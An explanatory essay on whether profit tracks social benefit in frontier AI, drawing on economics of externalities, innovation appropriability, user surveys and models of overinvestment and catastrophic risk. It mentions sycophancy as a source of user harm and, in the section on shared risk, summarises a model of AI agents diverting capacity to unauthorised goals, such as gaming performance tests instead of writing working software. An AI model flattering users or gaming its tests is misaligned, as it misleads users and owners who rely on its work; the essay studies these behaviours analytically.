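# When Commercial Profit Tracks Social Benefit in Frontier AI

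## What profit measures and what it leaves out

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the products built on them, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Private companies build most of these systems and put their researchers and computing power into capabilities that somebody will pay for. Many people assume that a profitable capability is probably good for society, and that the more profitable of two capabilities is probably the better one.

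There is a decent argument for assuming that profit tracks social benefit. A customer who pays freely expects to get at least the price back in value, and a company that earns a profit has taken in more than it spent on staff, chips and electricity. So a profitable sale has turned resources into something worth more than the resources were. Economists have known for about a century where this can fail. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Arthur Pigou observed that industrialists generally look to the private return and not the social one, so self-interest evens out social returns only where the two coincide. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the long-term benefit of humanity.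 This duty would be unnecessary if these interests never conflicted.

### Who pays

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four kinds of income: consumer subscriptions, enterprise products, fees from developers who build on its models, and advertising, which helps fund a free version of ChatGPT. In August 2026, advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year on an annualised basis. That is small compared with the company's total annualised revenue, which was about $50 billion by the end of September, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. OpenAI's chief financial officer told investors in August that business customers now bring in more than consumers do, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*.

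Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that Anthropic has nearly 2,000 customers that each pay it $1 million or more a year, and that its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Fried also reports that 5 to 7 per cent of revenue, which is counted the same way as the rest, came from customers who were breaking Anthropic's policies or terms of service.

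Governments also buy AI. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza 2026) puts US federal commitments on AI contracts at $7.2 billion in 2026, with a potential value of $91.8 billion, nearly all of it at the Department of Defense. These figures cover all kinds of AI, so frontier models account for only part of them. But the Pentagon also deals directly with frontier developers. In July 2025 it chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for national security work (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle 2026) describes a close relationship with all four, drawing on records that the news outlet The Intercept sued to obtain.

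Investors also pay, and they pay before everyone else. By Dina's account, OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for each dollar it earned. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion and made an operating loss of $567 million. Investors who expect profits later cover these losses. Anthropic's share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). These investors are buying a claim on future profit, and the future benefit to society could be much larger or smaller than that profit. Jonathan Tower, a venture investor whom Forlini interviewed, thinks AI could prove the most important technology of a lifetime and still lose its backers huge sums.

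Advertising revenue comes from advertisers rather than users, so it can rise while users get less. *To Better Forecast AI, We Need to Learn Where Its Money Is Pointing* (O'Reilly, Strauss and colleagues, 2024) gives Amazon's shop as an example. The sponsored products that shoppers clicked most were on average 17 per cent more expensive, and 33 per cent lower in the ranking by Amazon's own algorithms. Amazon disputes the research, saying it overstates limited data. The evidence is also about shopping, and advertisements in a chatbot may work differently. Still, it shows why a payment from an advertiser is weaker evidence of value to users than a payment from the users themselves.

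### The sum

Social benefit is the total gain to everyone affected, minus the total cost to everyone affected, including people who neither buy nor sell. It breaks down like this:

*Social benefit = profit + consumer surplus ± effects on outsiders − buyers' mistakes − profit merely taken from rivals*

Profit is the only one of these terms that appears in a company's accounts. Economists usually speak of producer surplus, which is what sellers earn above their costs of supply. The two are equal if those costs include research and training and both are measured over the whole life of a capability. Over a single quarter they can differ widely, which is one reason OpenAI's losses are weak evidence about social benefit.

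Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid, minus what they did pay. A programmer who would pay $200 a month for a coding assistant, and pays $20, has a monthly surplus of $180 that does not appear in any accounts. When a developer cuts its prices, money moves from profit to consumer surplus, and their total stays the same or rises a little because more people buy. OpenAI cut prices repeatedly in 2026 and Anthropic offered discounts, so thin margins in this industry could easily coexist with large benefits.

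Free products make the measurement harder because there is no price to start from. Researchers can instead ask about people's willingness to accept, which is the smallest payment for which they would give up something they already have. But the answers can overstate how much a product benefits people. Someone might want $50 to leave a network that all their friends use, yet be happier if the network shut down. Economists call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, though they would prefer that it did not exist.

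An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. It can be a benefit, as when competitors learn from one company's discovery, but most of the argument about AI concerns the costs. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) covers many candidates, from lost jobs and misinformation to catastrophic risk. Its simplest case is electricity. The utility AEP Ohio told households to expect their bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres.

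Faivre and Cen describe two ways data centres can raise other customers' electricity bills. In the first, data centres only push up the price of power. Households lose roughly what power producers gain, so the two cancel in the sum, however much the households mind. In the second, a utility builds capacity for data centres that then use less than it planned, and recovers the money from its other customers. Outsiders then pay for capacity that nobody needed, and only the resources wasted on it are clearly a loss to society as a whole.

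Some external costs are only risks. An uncompensated risk is a chance of harm to others for which the firm creating it neither pays nor expects to pay in full. If the harm never happens, the risk does not appear in anyone's accounts.

Economists call buyers' mistakes internalities, meaning harms that buyers do to themselves and fail to weigh when they choose, as with a habit they regret. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users without good reason, is a plausible source of them. A user who enjoys hearing that a bad business plan is brilliant will keep subscribing, and the harm from the mistake comes later. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an August 2026 essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, argues that developers choose to train models that please users in this way.

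The last term is business stealing, which is profit that a firm gains by taking customers from rivals, without adding equal value for society. In radio, for example, a new station that wins its whole audience from existing stations can cover its costs by selling that audience to advertisers, while the town listens to about as much radio as before and supports one more transmitter. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* uses data on listening, advertising prices and the number of stations in 135 US metropolitan markets to estimate the resulting waste. The waste shrinks if the new station lowers prices or adds variety. Something similar presumably happens between AI developers. Forlini notes that software engineers have been moving towards OpenAI's models since its price cuts. Some of the business OpenAI gained must have come from Anthropic, though revenue figures do not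 show how much.

### Two invented capabilities

The numbers in this example are made up and could be in millions of dollars. A company can build capability A or capability B.

| | Capability A | Capability B |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 10 | 12 |
| Consumer surplus, as buyers see it | 40 | 8 |
| Buyers' mistakes | 0 | −6 |
| Effects on outsiders | −5 | −20 |
| Profit taken from rivals | 0 | 0 |
| **Social benefit** | **45** | **−6** |

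Both capabilities are profitable. A company with the staff and chips for only one will build B, which leaves society 6 worse off than if it had built nothing and 51 worse off than if it had built A.

Most of A's value goes to its buyers. The company keeps 10 out of 45, or about 22 per cent. The share of an innovation's social value that the innovator captures as profit is called its appropriability. In practice it may be far lower than 22 per cent. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that the average for US innovators was 2.2 per cent. Low appropriability means that A's profit understates its benefit, and it is also why the company passes A over.

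B's cost to outsiders might be a steady 20, as with smoke from a chimney, or a 1% chance of causing 2,000 in damage, which also averages 20. In the second case, B would look like a modest success 99 times out of 100, with a social benefit of 14, and anyone who judged it by its record would approve of it. If the company is worth less than 2,000, it could not pay for the damage even if a court ordered it to.

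A and B can be the same technology. The essay on Schneier's website describes a hypothetical AI assistant for doctors. It could give each doctor more time with patients, or the practice's managers could use it to give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss four others. The essay argues that market incentives determine which happens.

### Sign, ranking and the next dollar

The claim that profit "tracks" social benefit can be about sign, meaning that a profitable capability does more good than harm, or about ranking, meaning that the more profitable of two capabilities is also the more beneficial. Both claims fail in the example, but one can hold without the other. If B's harm to outsiders were 10 instead of 20, its social benefit would be 4. Both capabilities would then do more good than harm, so the claim about sign would hold. But the company would still choose B over A, and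 society would still forgo 41 in social benefit.

People easily confuse claims about sign with claims about ranking. Evidence that customers love a product, or that most new technologies have benefited society, bears mainly on sign, and it is the evidence one wants when deciding whether to permit a capability. It is much weaker evidence that companies are working on the right things, because researchers and chips that go into one capability are not available for another. Economists use the term "direction of innovation" for which technologies get developed, as distinct from how much is spent on research overall, and claims about direction are claims about ranking.

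A capability may also lose money and still do a great deal of good, if its buyers are poor or its benefits reach people who never pay for it. A study that looks only at products that reached the market will miss these cases.

The total effect of a capability also differs from the effect of spending a little more on it. Pigou based his analysis on the second. *The Economics of Welfare* values resources in any use by the satisfaction that the last increment yields there, and national income is largest when that value is equal across all uses. If it were higher in one use than another, moving some resources to the higher-value use would raise the total. Companies do even out returns in this way, but only their private returns.

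Capability A shows how far the total and the increment can differ. Suppose the company spends another 2 on it and gains 3 in revenue, all from a rival's customers, so its profit rises by 1. The rival loses that 3 in revenue but saves 1 in costs, for a loss of 2. The customers who switched find A slightly better than what they had, by an amount they value at 0.5. The extra spending therefore leaves society 0.5 worse off, even though A is still very beneficial overall, with a total of 44.5.

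If the company spent 1 on safeguards for B that cut the cost to outsiders from 20 to 12, its profit would fall to 11 but the total would rise from −6 to 1. On these numbers, the next dollar does the most good when spent on B, the more harmful capability, but the company loses money by spending it there. So a finding that AI has been good for the world so far does not show whether the next billion dollars of AI spending will be, or how it should be spent.

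Writers on whether profit tracks social benefit in AI take roughly three positions. Some hold that profitable AI is mostly beneficial, because innovators keep so little of the value they create that buyers' gains outweigh most side effects. Others think profit is a poor guide wherever outsiders bear the cost, especially when that cost is a risk too large for any firm to cover. A third group accepts that most profitable capabilities may do some good but objects that markets develop the wrong ones. The three groups disagree about how large the costs to outsiders are compared with buyers' gains, whether people's choices show what is good for them, and whether customers, investors and courts make safety profitable.

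## The case that profitable AI is mostly beneficial AI

People who think profitable AI is mostly beneficial usually begin by arguing that buyers are well placed to judge what helps them. A law firm knows which of its documents take too long to draft, and a games studio knows which parts of its code keep breaking. Each can try a model for a few dollars and stop paying if it doesn't help. No regulator has this knowledge, and much of it would be out of date by the time anyone had collected it.

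The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices collect information spread across many people. An AI developer, for example, doesn't need to know why thousands of firms want better coding tools, only that they will pay for them. Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, extends this argument to technology in general in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, probably the best-known statement of the optimistic position. He argues that a sale happens only if it benefits both sides, that high prices attract entrepreneurs who drive prices down, and that sellers who lose their customers must learn or close.

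The market for AI models fits this description fairly well. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) reconstructed weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers buy access to models from nearly every major developer. They found that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 70 per cent a year. The fall comes from new models that offer more for the money, since developers rarely cut the price of an existing model.

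A typical frontier model on OpenRouter loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from rivals take about four fifths of what it loses. The market is growing so fast that a model's revenue in dollars can hold steady while its share falls. Even so, a developer with a better model has only months before a rival offers a better one, and its customers can switch.

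### From 7 per cent to 2.2 per cent

If competition always works like this, innovators should keep little of the value they create. The usual evidence for this is Nordhaus's estimate that they keep 2.2 per cent. The estimate covers US non-farm business from 1948 to 2001 and measures Schumpeterian profits, which are profits from innovation above the normal return to investment and risk-taking.

*Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the work, gives the two numbers behind the estimate. Innovators capture about 7 per cent of the social gain in the first year, and their profits then shrink by 20 per cent a year as patents expire and competitors imitate the invention or improve on it.

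Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society, permanently. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, $4.48 in the third and less than $1 by the tenth, while society goes on gaining $100 every year. Comparing the two streams requires a discount rate, which sets how much less a dollar counts for each year one has to wait for it. The captured share is then

*share captured = a × r ÷ (r + d)*

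where *a* is the first-year share (7 per cent), *d* is the rate at which profits erode (20 per cent) and *r* is the discount rate. A discount rate of about 9 per cent reproduces Nordhaus's figure. The innovator's stream is then worth about $26 today and society's about $1,211, and 26 is 2.2 per cent of 1,211. At a discount rate of 5 per cent the answer would be 1.4 per cent, because the distant years, when the innovator earns almost nothing, would count for more. In a later paper, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus made estimates for major industries as well and again concluded that innovators capture a tiny fraction.

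Cafe Hayek, a market-minded economics blog, took this up at once. Its post *What a Bargain!* (2004) calculated that society pays $2.20 for every $100 of benefit from innovation, and asked why innovators work for so little. One answer, which the post credits to Nordhaus, is that they overestimate what they will earn.

Investors can make the same mistake. Nordhaus calculated that if internet-era entrepreneurs had kept 90 per cent of the value they created, their companies' worth would have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. He estimated that they could keep only enough to justify a rise of $400 billion. The optimistic position is therefore compatible with an AI crash, because users would keep the technology even though shareholders lost money.

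Andreessen rounds the estimate to 2 per cent and concludes that innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". He also argues in the manifesto that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, such as those from car crashes and pandemics. Nordhaus's figures imply that each dollar of innovators' profit comes with about $44 of benefit for everyone else. The harm from a typical innovation's side effects would therefore have to exceed $45 per dollar of profit for society to be worse off.

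But the 50:1 ratio describes how producers and their customers divided the gains from productivity growth. A factory that doubles its output and pollutes a river still counts as more productive in these statistics. Nordhaus did not set out to subtract such harms, so we cannot conclude from his estimate that innovations were worth having once those harms are counted. And if the developer of a harmful capability bears as small a share of the harm as it captures of the benefit, other people bear almost all of the harm.

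### What users say AI is worth to them

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of what buyers gain from AI. In July 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,491 US adults who use AI tools, and in March 2026 they surveyed another 1,908. They recruited people through the survey platform Prolific, with quotas to match the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. The survey asked whether people would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, for one month starting the next morning in exchange for money. Each person saw one hypothetical offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

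More people accept as the offer rises. The researchers fitted a curve to these answers and used it to estimate users' willingness to accept. The median is the offer that half of users would take, and the mean is the area under the curve up to $500.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean willingness to accept, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median, per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| US users | 99 million | 115 million |
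| Total consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The last row is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by twelve. It is already net of subscription fees, because someone who gives up a tool also stops paying for it. In *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that updates the study, Nguyen puts the total for July 2026 at $183 billion. Individual valuations fell slightly after March, so the increase in the total came from new users.

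Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion in 2025, a figure based on a forecast by the research firm Gartner. US users' surplus in July 2025 was about eight times that revenue. Even if all the revenue had been profit, developers would have kept only 11 per cent of the revenue and surplus combined.

This comparison is already out of date, because OpenAI alone now takes in more than three times as much, although its revenue includes business customers and other countries. At the third-quarter rate, its losses would come to about $44 billion a year, and subtracting all of that from the $183 billion benefit to US users would still leave about $139 billion. This calculation omits both other developers' losses and the benefit to users in other countries. The optimists therefore have a good case that the net benefit to buyers and sellers is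 positive.

### Who holds the surplus

In March 2026, the mean payment users would need to give up AI for a month was about eleven times the median. Half of users would have accepted $11.40 or less, so they account for under 5 per cent of the total surplus. The other half must value AI at an average of at least about $237 a month. Nguyen also takes the gap to mean that a small number of users get outsized value.

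A sum of gains is the same however unevenly people share it, but this unevenness makes the total depend on a few answers. About 12 per cent of respondents refused even $500, and counting them at $500 each accounts for about $60 of the $124.50 mean. The survey doesn't show why they refused. If they need AI for their work, the true figure is higher, because the method caps the value they place on it at $500. If some refused because they disliked the question or knew that nobody would pay them, the true figure is lower.

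The study also found that regular AI users had median valuations $36.90 a month higher than infrequent users, while a paid subscription added only $2.90 after the researchers accounted for other differences. The subscription figure is low partly because the measure excludes what subscribers already pay. Still, the results suggest that a developer who looked only at subscriptions would miss much of the benefit, which goes to heavy users on free plans.

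The survey excluded people who had never used AI, and it did not ask users how much other people's use of AI harms them. An illustrator who has lost commissions to image generators may therefore not be counted in the $172 billion, while one who uses AI to keep up with competitors is counted only as a satisfied user. A product market trap would also score highly in the survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that theirs is not a full welfare analysis. It leaves out producers' profits and effects such as digital addiction, lost expertise and faster scientific discovery, some of which would raise the total.

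The study's figures imply that about 91 million US adults under 65 did not use generative AI in early 2026. The missing costs would cancel the surplus if they averaged about $158 a month for each of them. Higher electricity bills are far smaller than that, though losing a job could cost someone many times as much. A 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster costing $17 trillion would also cancel the surplus, and no survey of users could detect that risk.

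### From the average to one capability

Nordhaus's average covers half a century of innovation, and the Stanford surveys cover every AI tool at once, so neither was designed to assess a single capability. The average is a reasonable starting guess for someone who knows only that a capability makes money, but it becomes much less useful once they know what the capability does. A tool that drafts contracts and a tool that writes convincing messages for fraudsters might earn the same profit, and using the average would then produce the same estimate of social benefit for both.

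The share that innovators keep also varies widely around the average. The NBER summary contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and nobody can charge much for it, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents can let a company keep a large fraction of the gains. If every innovator kept exactly 2.2 per cent, the most profitable innovations would always be the most valuable. When shares differ, they may not be. A company that could keep 1 per cent of something worth $1 billion, or 20 per cent of something worth $100 million, would earn twice as much from the second. The evidence that innovators keep little on average therefore supports the optimists' view that profitable innovations are mostly beneficial, but it gives almost no support to the idea that the most profitable ones are the most beneficial. Some optimists reply that nobody can choose technology's direction anyway,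 which is a separate claim.

The Stanford figure has a similar problem. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how much they valued AI, and people who used several tools did not value it more than people who used one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the average user can easily substitute one tool for another. If one company's chatbot disappeared, most of its users would probably switch and lose little. Most of the $183 billion therefore comes from the technology as a whole, and a company's next model adds only its advantage over the best alternative.

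### Whether competition produces too much capability

A developer deciding how much to spend on a better model looks at its own profit, and this leaves out two effects on other people. Part of the improvement's value goes to customers as consumer surplus, which gives the developer too little reason to invest. Business stealing gives it too much, because the developer ignores what its rivals lose. Zhang and colleagues show that developers overinvest in capability if the profit they take from rivals is larger than the surplus they fail to capture, and underinvest if it is smaller. The ratio of the two is

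*B ÷ U = λ × m × (1 − s₀ − s)*

Here *B* is the profit taken from rivals and *U* is the uncaptured surplus. λ measures how strongly buyers respond to price, and *m* is the gross margin, the part of the price left after the cost of running the model. The developer's own market share is *s*, and *s₀* is the share held by alternatives that earn no rival a profit, such as freely available models. The term in brackets is therefore the market share of profitable rivals. Developers overinvest when the ratio is above 1.

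Buyers' sensitivity to capability does not appear in the formula because its two effects cancel out. When buyers care more about capability, an improvement draws more customers from rivals, but its value to those who buy it rises in the same proportion.

In Zhang and colleagues' central case, three large developers each hold 27 per cent of the market and the unprofitable alternatives hold 19 per cent, so each developer's two large rivals together hold 54 per cent. With λ at 1.87 and a margin of 73 per cent, the ratio is 1.87 × 0.73 × 0.54, or about 0.74, so developers invest too little.

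Their estimates also imply how much developers underinvest in improvements. If an improvement gives buyers $100 million in benefits that they don't pay for, rivals lose $74 million and the developer's profit rises by about $150 million. Society gains $176 million, about 17 per cent more than the developer does. If the improvement costs $160 million, the developer will not make it, and society will miss out on a net gain of $16 million.

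The value of λ is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues had no price experiment to draw on, and their methods give estimates from 0.69 to about 2. But at a high margin of 80 per cent, developers would overinvest only if λ exceeded 2.3, which is above all of these estimates. The gap has narrowed, with the ratio rising from 0.64 in the period up to May 2025 to 0.79 afterwards, because unprofitable alternatives lost market share and more of each developer's new customers came from profitable rivals.

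The data come from software makers who can switch models by editing a line of code, and about half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies is programming. The data do not cover chatbot subscribers or large companies with negotiated contracts. The main calculation also assumes that rivals do not change their plans in response, although a simulated contest in which they do gives the same result.

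*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, the rewards for a more skilled AI rise so steeply that companies overinvest just to stay ahead, and most of them never recover the money. It cites, as an example, the roughly $700 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle planned to spend on AI in 2026. Google planned to spend $185 billion of this, more than its 2025 cash flow of $165 billion.

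Both papers could be right. Companies may spend more than they will ever earn back and still spend less than their customers' gains would justify, much as investors did with the early internet. Zhang and colleagues' estimate deserves more weight on whether society gets too much capability, because they inferred buyers' gains from actual purchases.

However, their sum includes only developers and buyers. If an improvement also does harm *H* to outsiders, developers overinvest whenever *B* + *H* is greater than *U*. In the example above, that takes an *H* of only $26 million, about a sixth of the developer's gain.

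## The case that profit misleads when outsiders bear the cost

People who distrust profit as a guide to AI object to products that harm people who took no part in the sale. They can still accept much of the optimists' case. Competition works well for a tool that drafts contracts or fixes code, because the buyer and the seller feel nearly all of its effects.

The argument is Pigou's. One of Pigou's examples was the railway, whose engines threw out sparks that burned the woods beside the track. A railway that doesn't pay for the woods will run any train whose fares cover the coal and the crew, including trains that destroy more timber than the journey is worth. If we leave aside buyers' mistakes and business stealing, a profitable product lowers social benefit when

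*uncompensated cost to outsiders > profit + consumer surplus*

How easily a product meets this condition depends on how much of its value the seller keeps. Nordhaus's average implies a threshold of $45 in harm per dollar of profit, but the threshold falls to $2 if the seller keeps half the value.

A product can do a great deal of good overall even if the last unit sold does harm, because a much smaller cost to outsiders is enough to make that unit harmful than to make the whole product harmful. Most economic models of AI risk show this milder failure, and only some show a profitable product that society would be better off without.

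Data centres are the simplest case. Besides the electricity bills described earlier, Faivre and Cen cite reports of changes in water pressure that can interrupt supply in nearby communities, and of grid upgrades that local taxpayers often finance. Ohio has shifted some of the cost back to large data centres by making them pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, whether they use it or not. These costs depend on how much computing a capability needs and hardly at all on what it does, so they reduce the benefit of all AI somewhat but don't help much in telling a good capability from a bad one.

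### Breaches that spread beyond the firm

Security breaches depend much more on what a system can do. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend defending it. More capable AI earns more per use, but Choi assumes that firms also give it wider access to their data and systems than their controls can contain, so a breach does more damage. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 74 per cent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed.

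The losses a firm would suffer from a breach limit how much AI it deploys. Where breaches are expensive, better AI can even lead a firm to deploy less, because the expected damage and the cost of defence grow faster than the productivity gain. But a breach at a hospital or a bank also hurts patients, customers and business partners, and the firm doesn't count their losses when it decides how much to deploy.

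Choi illustrates this with four industries. The table gives Choi's deployment levels and the profits and losses that follow from the model's formulas. All figures are in the model's units except those in the first column, which are ratios. The socially best level is the deployment a regulator would set if the firm still chose its own security spending.

| | Outsiders' loss per $1 the firm loses | Firm's deployment | Socially best deployment | Firm's profit | Outsiders' expected loss | Sum |
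|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | $0.30 | 2.62 | 2.26 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Industrial | $0.50 | 1.98 | 1.22 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Finance | $1.00 | 1.84 | 0.26 | 1.7 | 2.9 | −1.2 |
| Healthcare | $1.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | −2.5 |

All four firms make money, and all four deploy too much AI. The net benefit to society is still positive in retail and industry, but it is negative in finance and healthcare. In healthcare, the best level of deployment for society is zero.

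Deployment becomes harmful overall in more sectors as outsiders bear more of the loss from a breach. By Choi's formulas, this happens in healthcare once a breach costs outsiders 25 cents for each dollar it costs the firm. The threshold is 58 cents in finance, 66 cents in industry and $1.10 in retail.

Losses to outsiders also change how a firm should respond to better AI. In the finance example, the firm deploys more as AI improves once capability passes 1.25 on the model's scale. A planner who controlled both deployment and security and counted everyone's losses would keep cutting deployment until capability reached 2.5. Between those two points, the firm responds to better AI by increasing deployment when the planner would reduce it.

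These numbers are illustrative. Choi based the relative size of the firms' own losses on IBM's figures for the average cost of a breach, which run from $3.48 million in retail to $9.77 million in healthcare, but assumed the outsiders' share. The model also leaves out consumer surplus. If AI gave the hospital's patients benefits worth more than 2.5 that they didn't pay for, deployment there would be worthwhile. The model is therefore a good argument that firms deploy too much when breaches spread, but a weaker argument that the deployment does net harm.

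### A loss larger than the firm

In Choi's model, the firm can always pay its own share of the damage, and having to pay restrains it. A large enough disaster removes even that restraint, because a firm can lose no more than it is worth. Its shareholders lose the value of their shares, and whoever suffered the damage bears the rest.

In an invented example, a firm worth $500 billion can release a product that will earn it $2 billion and give buyers $6 billion in consumer surplus. The product has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs other people $10 trillion.

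| $ billion | As the firm counts it | As society counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 2 | 2 |
| Consumer surplus | not counted | 6 |
| Expected loss | −0.5 | −10 |
| **Total** | **1.5** | **−2** |

Even if a court would take everything the firm owns, its expected loss is a thousandth of $500 billion, or $500 million. If the disaster were twice as bad, society's expected loss on the product would grow from $2 billion to $12 billion, but the firm's calculation would not change.

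The firm would release the product at any risk below 1 in 250, while society should accept it only below 1 in 1,250. Between these two levels, the product is profitable for the firm but harmful to society. A smaller firm would accept even greater risks, since a start-up worth $5 billion would count a 1 in 1,000 risk as an expected loss of only $5 million.

The firm also underspends on safety. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would halve the risk. It would save society $5 billion on average and turn the product from harmful to beneficial, with a total benefit of $2 billion. But it would save the firm only $250 million, so the firm would not buy it.

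The weak point of this argument is the assumed probability. If the true risk were 1 in 2,000, the product would be worth $3 billion to society even without the safeguard. Nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000 by watching one product for a few years, so two people could look at the same record and disagree about whether the product without the safeguard does more good than harm. However, the firm's incentive is wrong whatever the probability is, because the firm counts only a twentieth of the damage.

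### When many firms share one risk

Often each firm adds only a little to a danger that all of them share. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models this case for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. In the model, the danger comes from AI agents that use computing power for purposes their owners did not intend.

Each firm in the model hands its AI capacity to an agent, which divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task. Pinter's running example is a software firm whose agent puts effort into passing performance tests instead of writing software that works. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and the test score. The owner cares only about profit but can't control how the agent divides the capacity.

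Market prices reduce this diversion. If agents everywhere divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI for their engineers to work with, so they want fewer engineers and wages fall. With useful AI scarcer and engineers cheaper, an extra hour of useful computing adds more to profit than before. Because the agent's objective includes profit, the agent diverts less than it otherwise would.

Shared risk weakens this restraint. In the model, total diversion across all firms raises the chance of a common disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. The disaster would cut profits but leave the test scores as they were. An agent diverts capacity up to the point where

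*share of profit expected to survive × extra profit from useful work = extra test score from diversion*

When other agents divert more, the first term falls, useful work counts for less, and this agent diverts more too. With one set of parameters, the economy can settle with agents diverting either 3 per cent or 87 per cent of capacity. But those parameters are severe. The disaster destroys 99 per cent of output and has a probability of about 14 per cent even in the better outcome.

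Pinter then asks how much AI capacity firms would choose to install. An owner foresees what its own agent will do but takes wages and the common risk as given. It therefore ignores three effects of everyone expanding together:

- Wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages diversion.
- The higher risk of disaster encourages still more diversion.
- The disaster itself becomes more likely.

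In the one-industry model, all three effects make private investment excessive, as long as agents divert some capacity and the feedback from risk isn't too strong. In Pinter's illustration, the last unit of capacity costs 0.200 and is worth 0.200 to its owner but only 0.141 to society, and the socially optimal level of capacity is 14 per cent below the market level. If owners hire their workers before the agent divides its time, the wage effect disappears but the other two remain. If owners could prevent diversion altogether, private investment would match the social optimum.

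The conclusion can reverse when there are two industries. Suppose a final product combines software with consumer devices. If device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful and software relatively scarce, so the price of software rises. Useful work in software then pays better, and the agents there divert less.

In Pinter's example, software agents divert 61 per cent of their capacity and device agents divert 0.25 per cent, so software has a lot of waste that could be recovered. Adding one unit of device capacity reduces total diversion by 0.021 units. Device makers can't charge for this benefit, so they invest too little, while software firms still invest too much.

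Pinter tried 27 combinations of how strongly agents in the two industries valued their test scores. Expanding device capacity raised welfare in 25 of them, though it reduced total diversion in only 14. The result disappears if buyers can easily substitute devices for software. Profit therefore misleads in both directions here, and a general cut in AI investment would also remove some investment that raises welfare.

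Pinter had no data on how much capacity real agents divert, so he asked versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok for three assessments each of a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms over one year. With their central answers, agents divert between 1 and 6.6 per cent of capacity, and the yearly chance of a common disaster is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. Combined with the models' estimates of the disaster's severity, these figures imply an expected loss of at most about 0.25 per cent of income a year. Shared risk adds almost nothing to diversion, and the outcome where agents divert most of their capacity does not occur.

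That is mildly reassuring, but the evidence is weak. The low diversion was largely an input that the AI models supplied, and they are the same kind of system whose reliability is in question. Pinter could not verify the exact model versions and did not ask about some parameters that affect the result. The AI models also supplied 36 further scenarios, two of which imply disaster probabilities of about 68 and 83 per cent. Pinter could also build a case with several possible outcomes using values within the ranges that one AI model gave. Pinter's model is more useful for showing how market discipline can weaken than for estimating how weak it is today.

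### How fast to adopt a dangerous technology

In Pinter's model, firms choose how much AI to install. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly each industry should switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one, so waiting has value.

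In their example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the industries using it could not switch back, and the damage in each would be between one and five times its output. The best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and in almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

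Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a technology should spread more slowly if its power grows faster. They assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so faster growth makes being stuck with it more harmful, while a short delay gives up little of a large future gain. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the output, the result reverses, and a faster-growing technology should spread more quickly.

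Private firms adopt AI too early because they count only the damage that falls on them. Industries can also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so an industry that should adopt last could go first.

The model may make the market look worse than it is, because it assumes that firms keep the whole value of their output as profit. If they kept only a small share, as Nordhaus's figures suggest, they would have less reason to hurry. That could partly offset the incentive to move too fast when outsiders bear the harm, but the two effects would not necessarily cancel in the industries where the danger is greatest.

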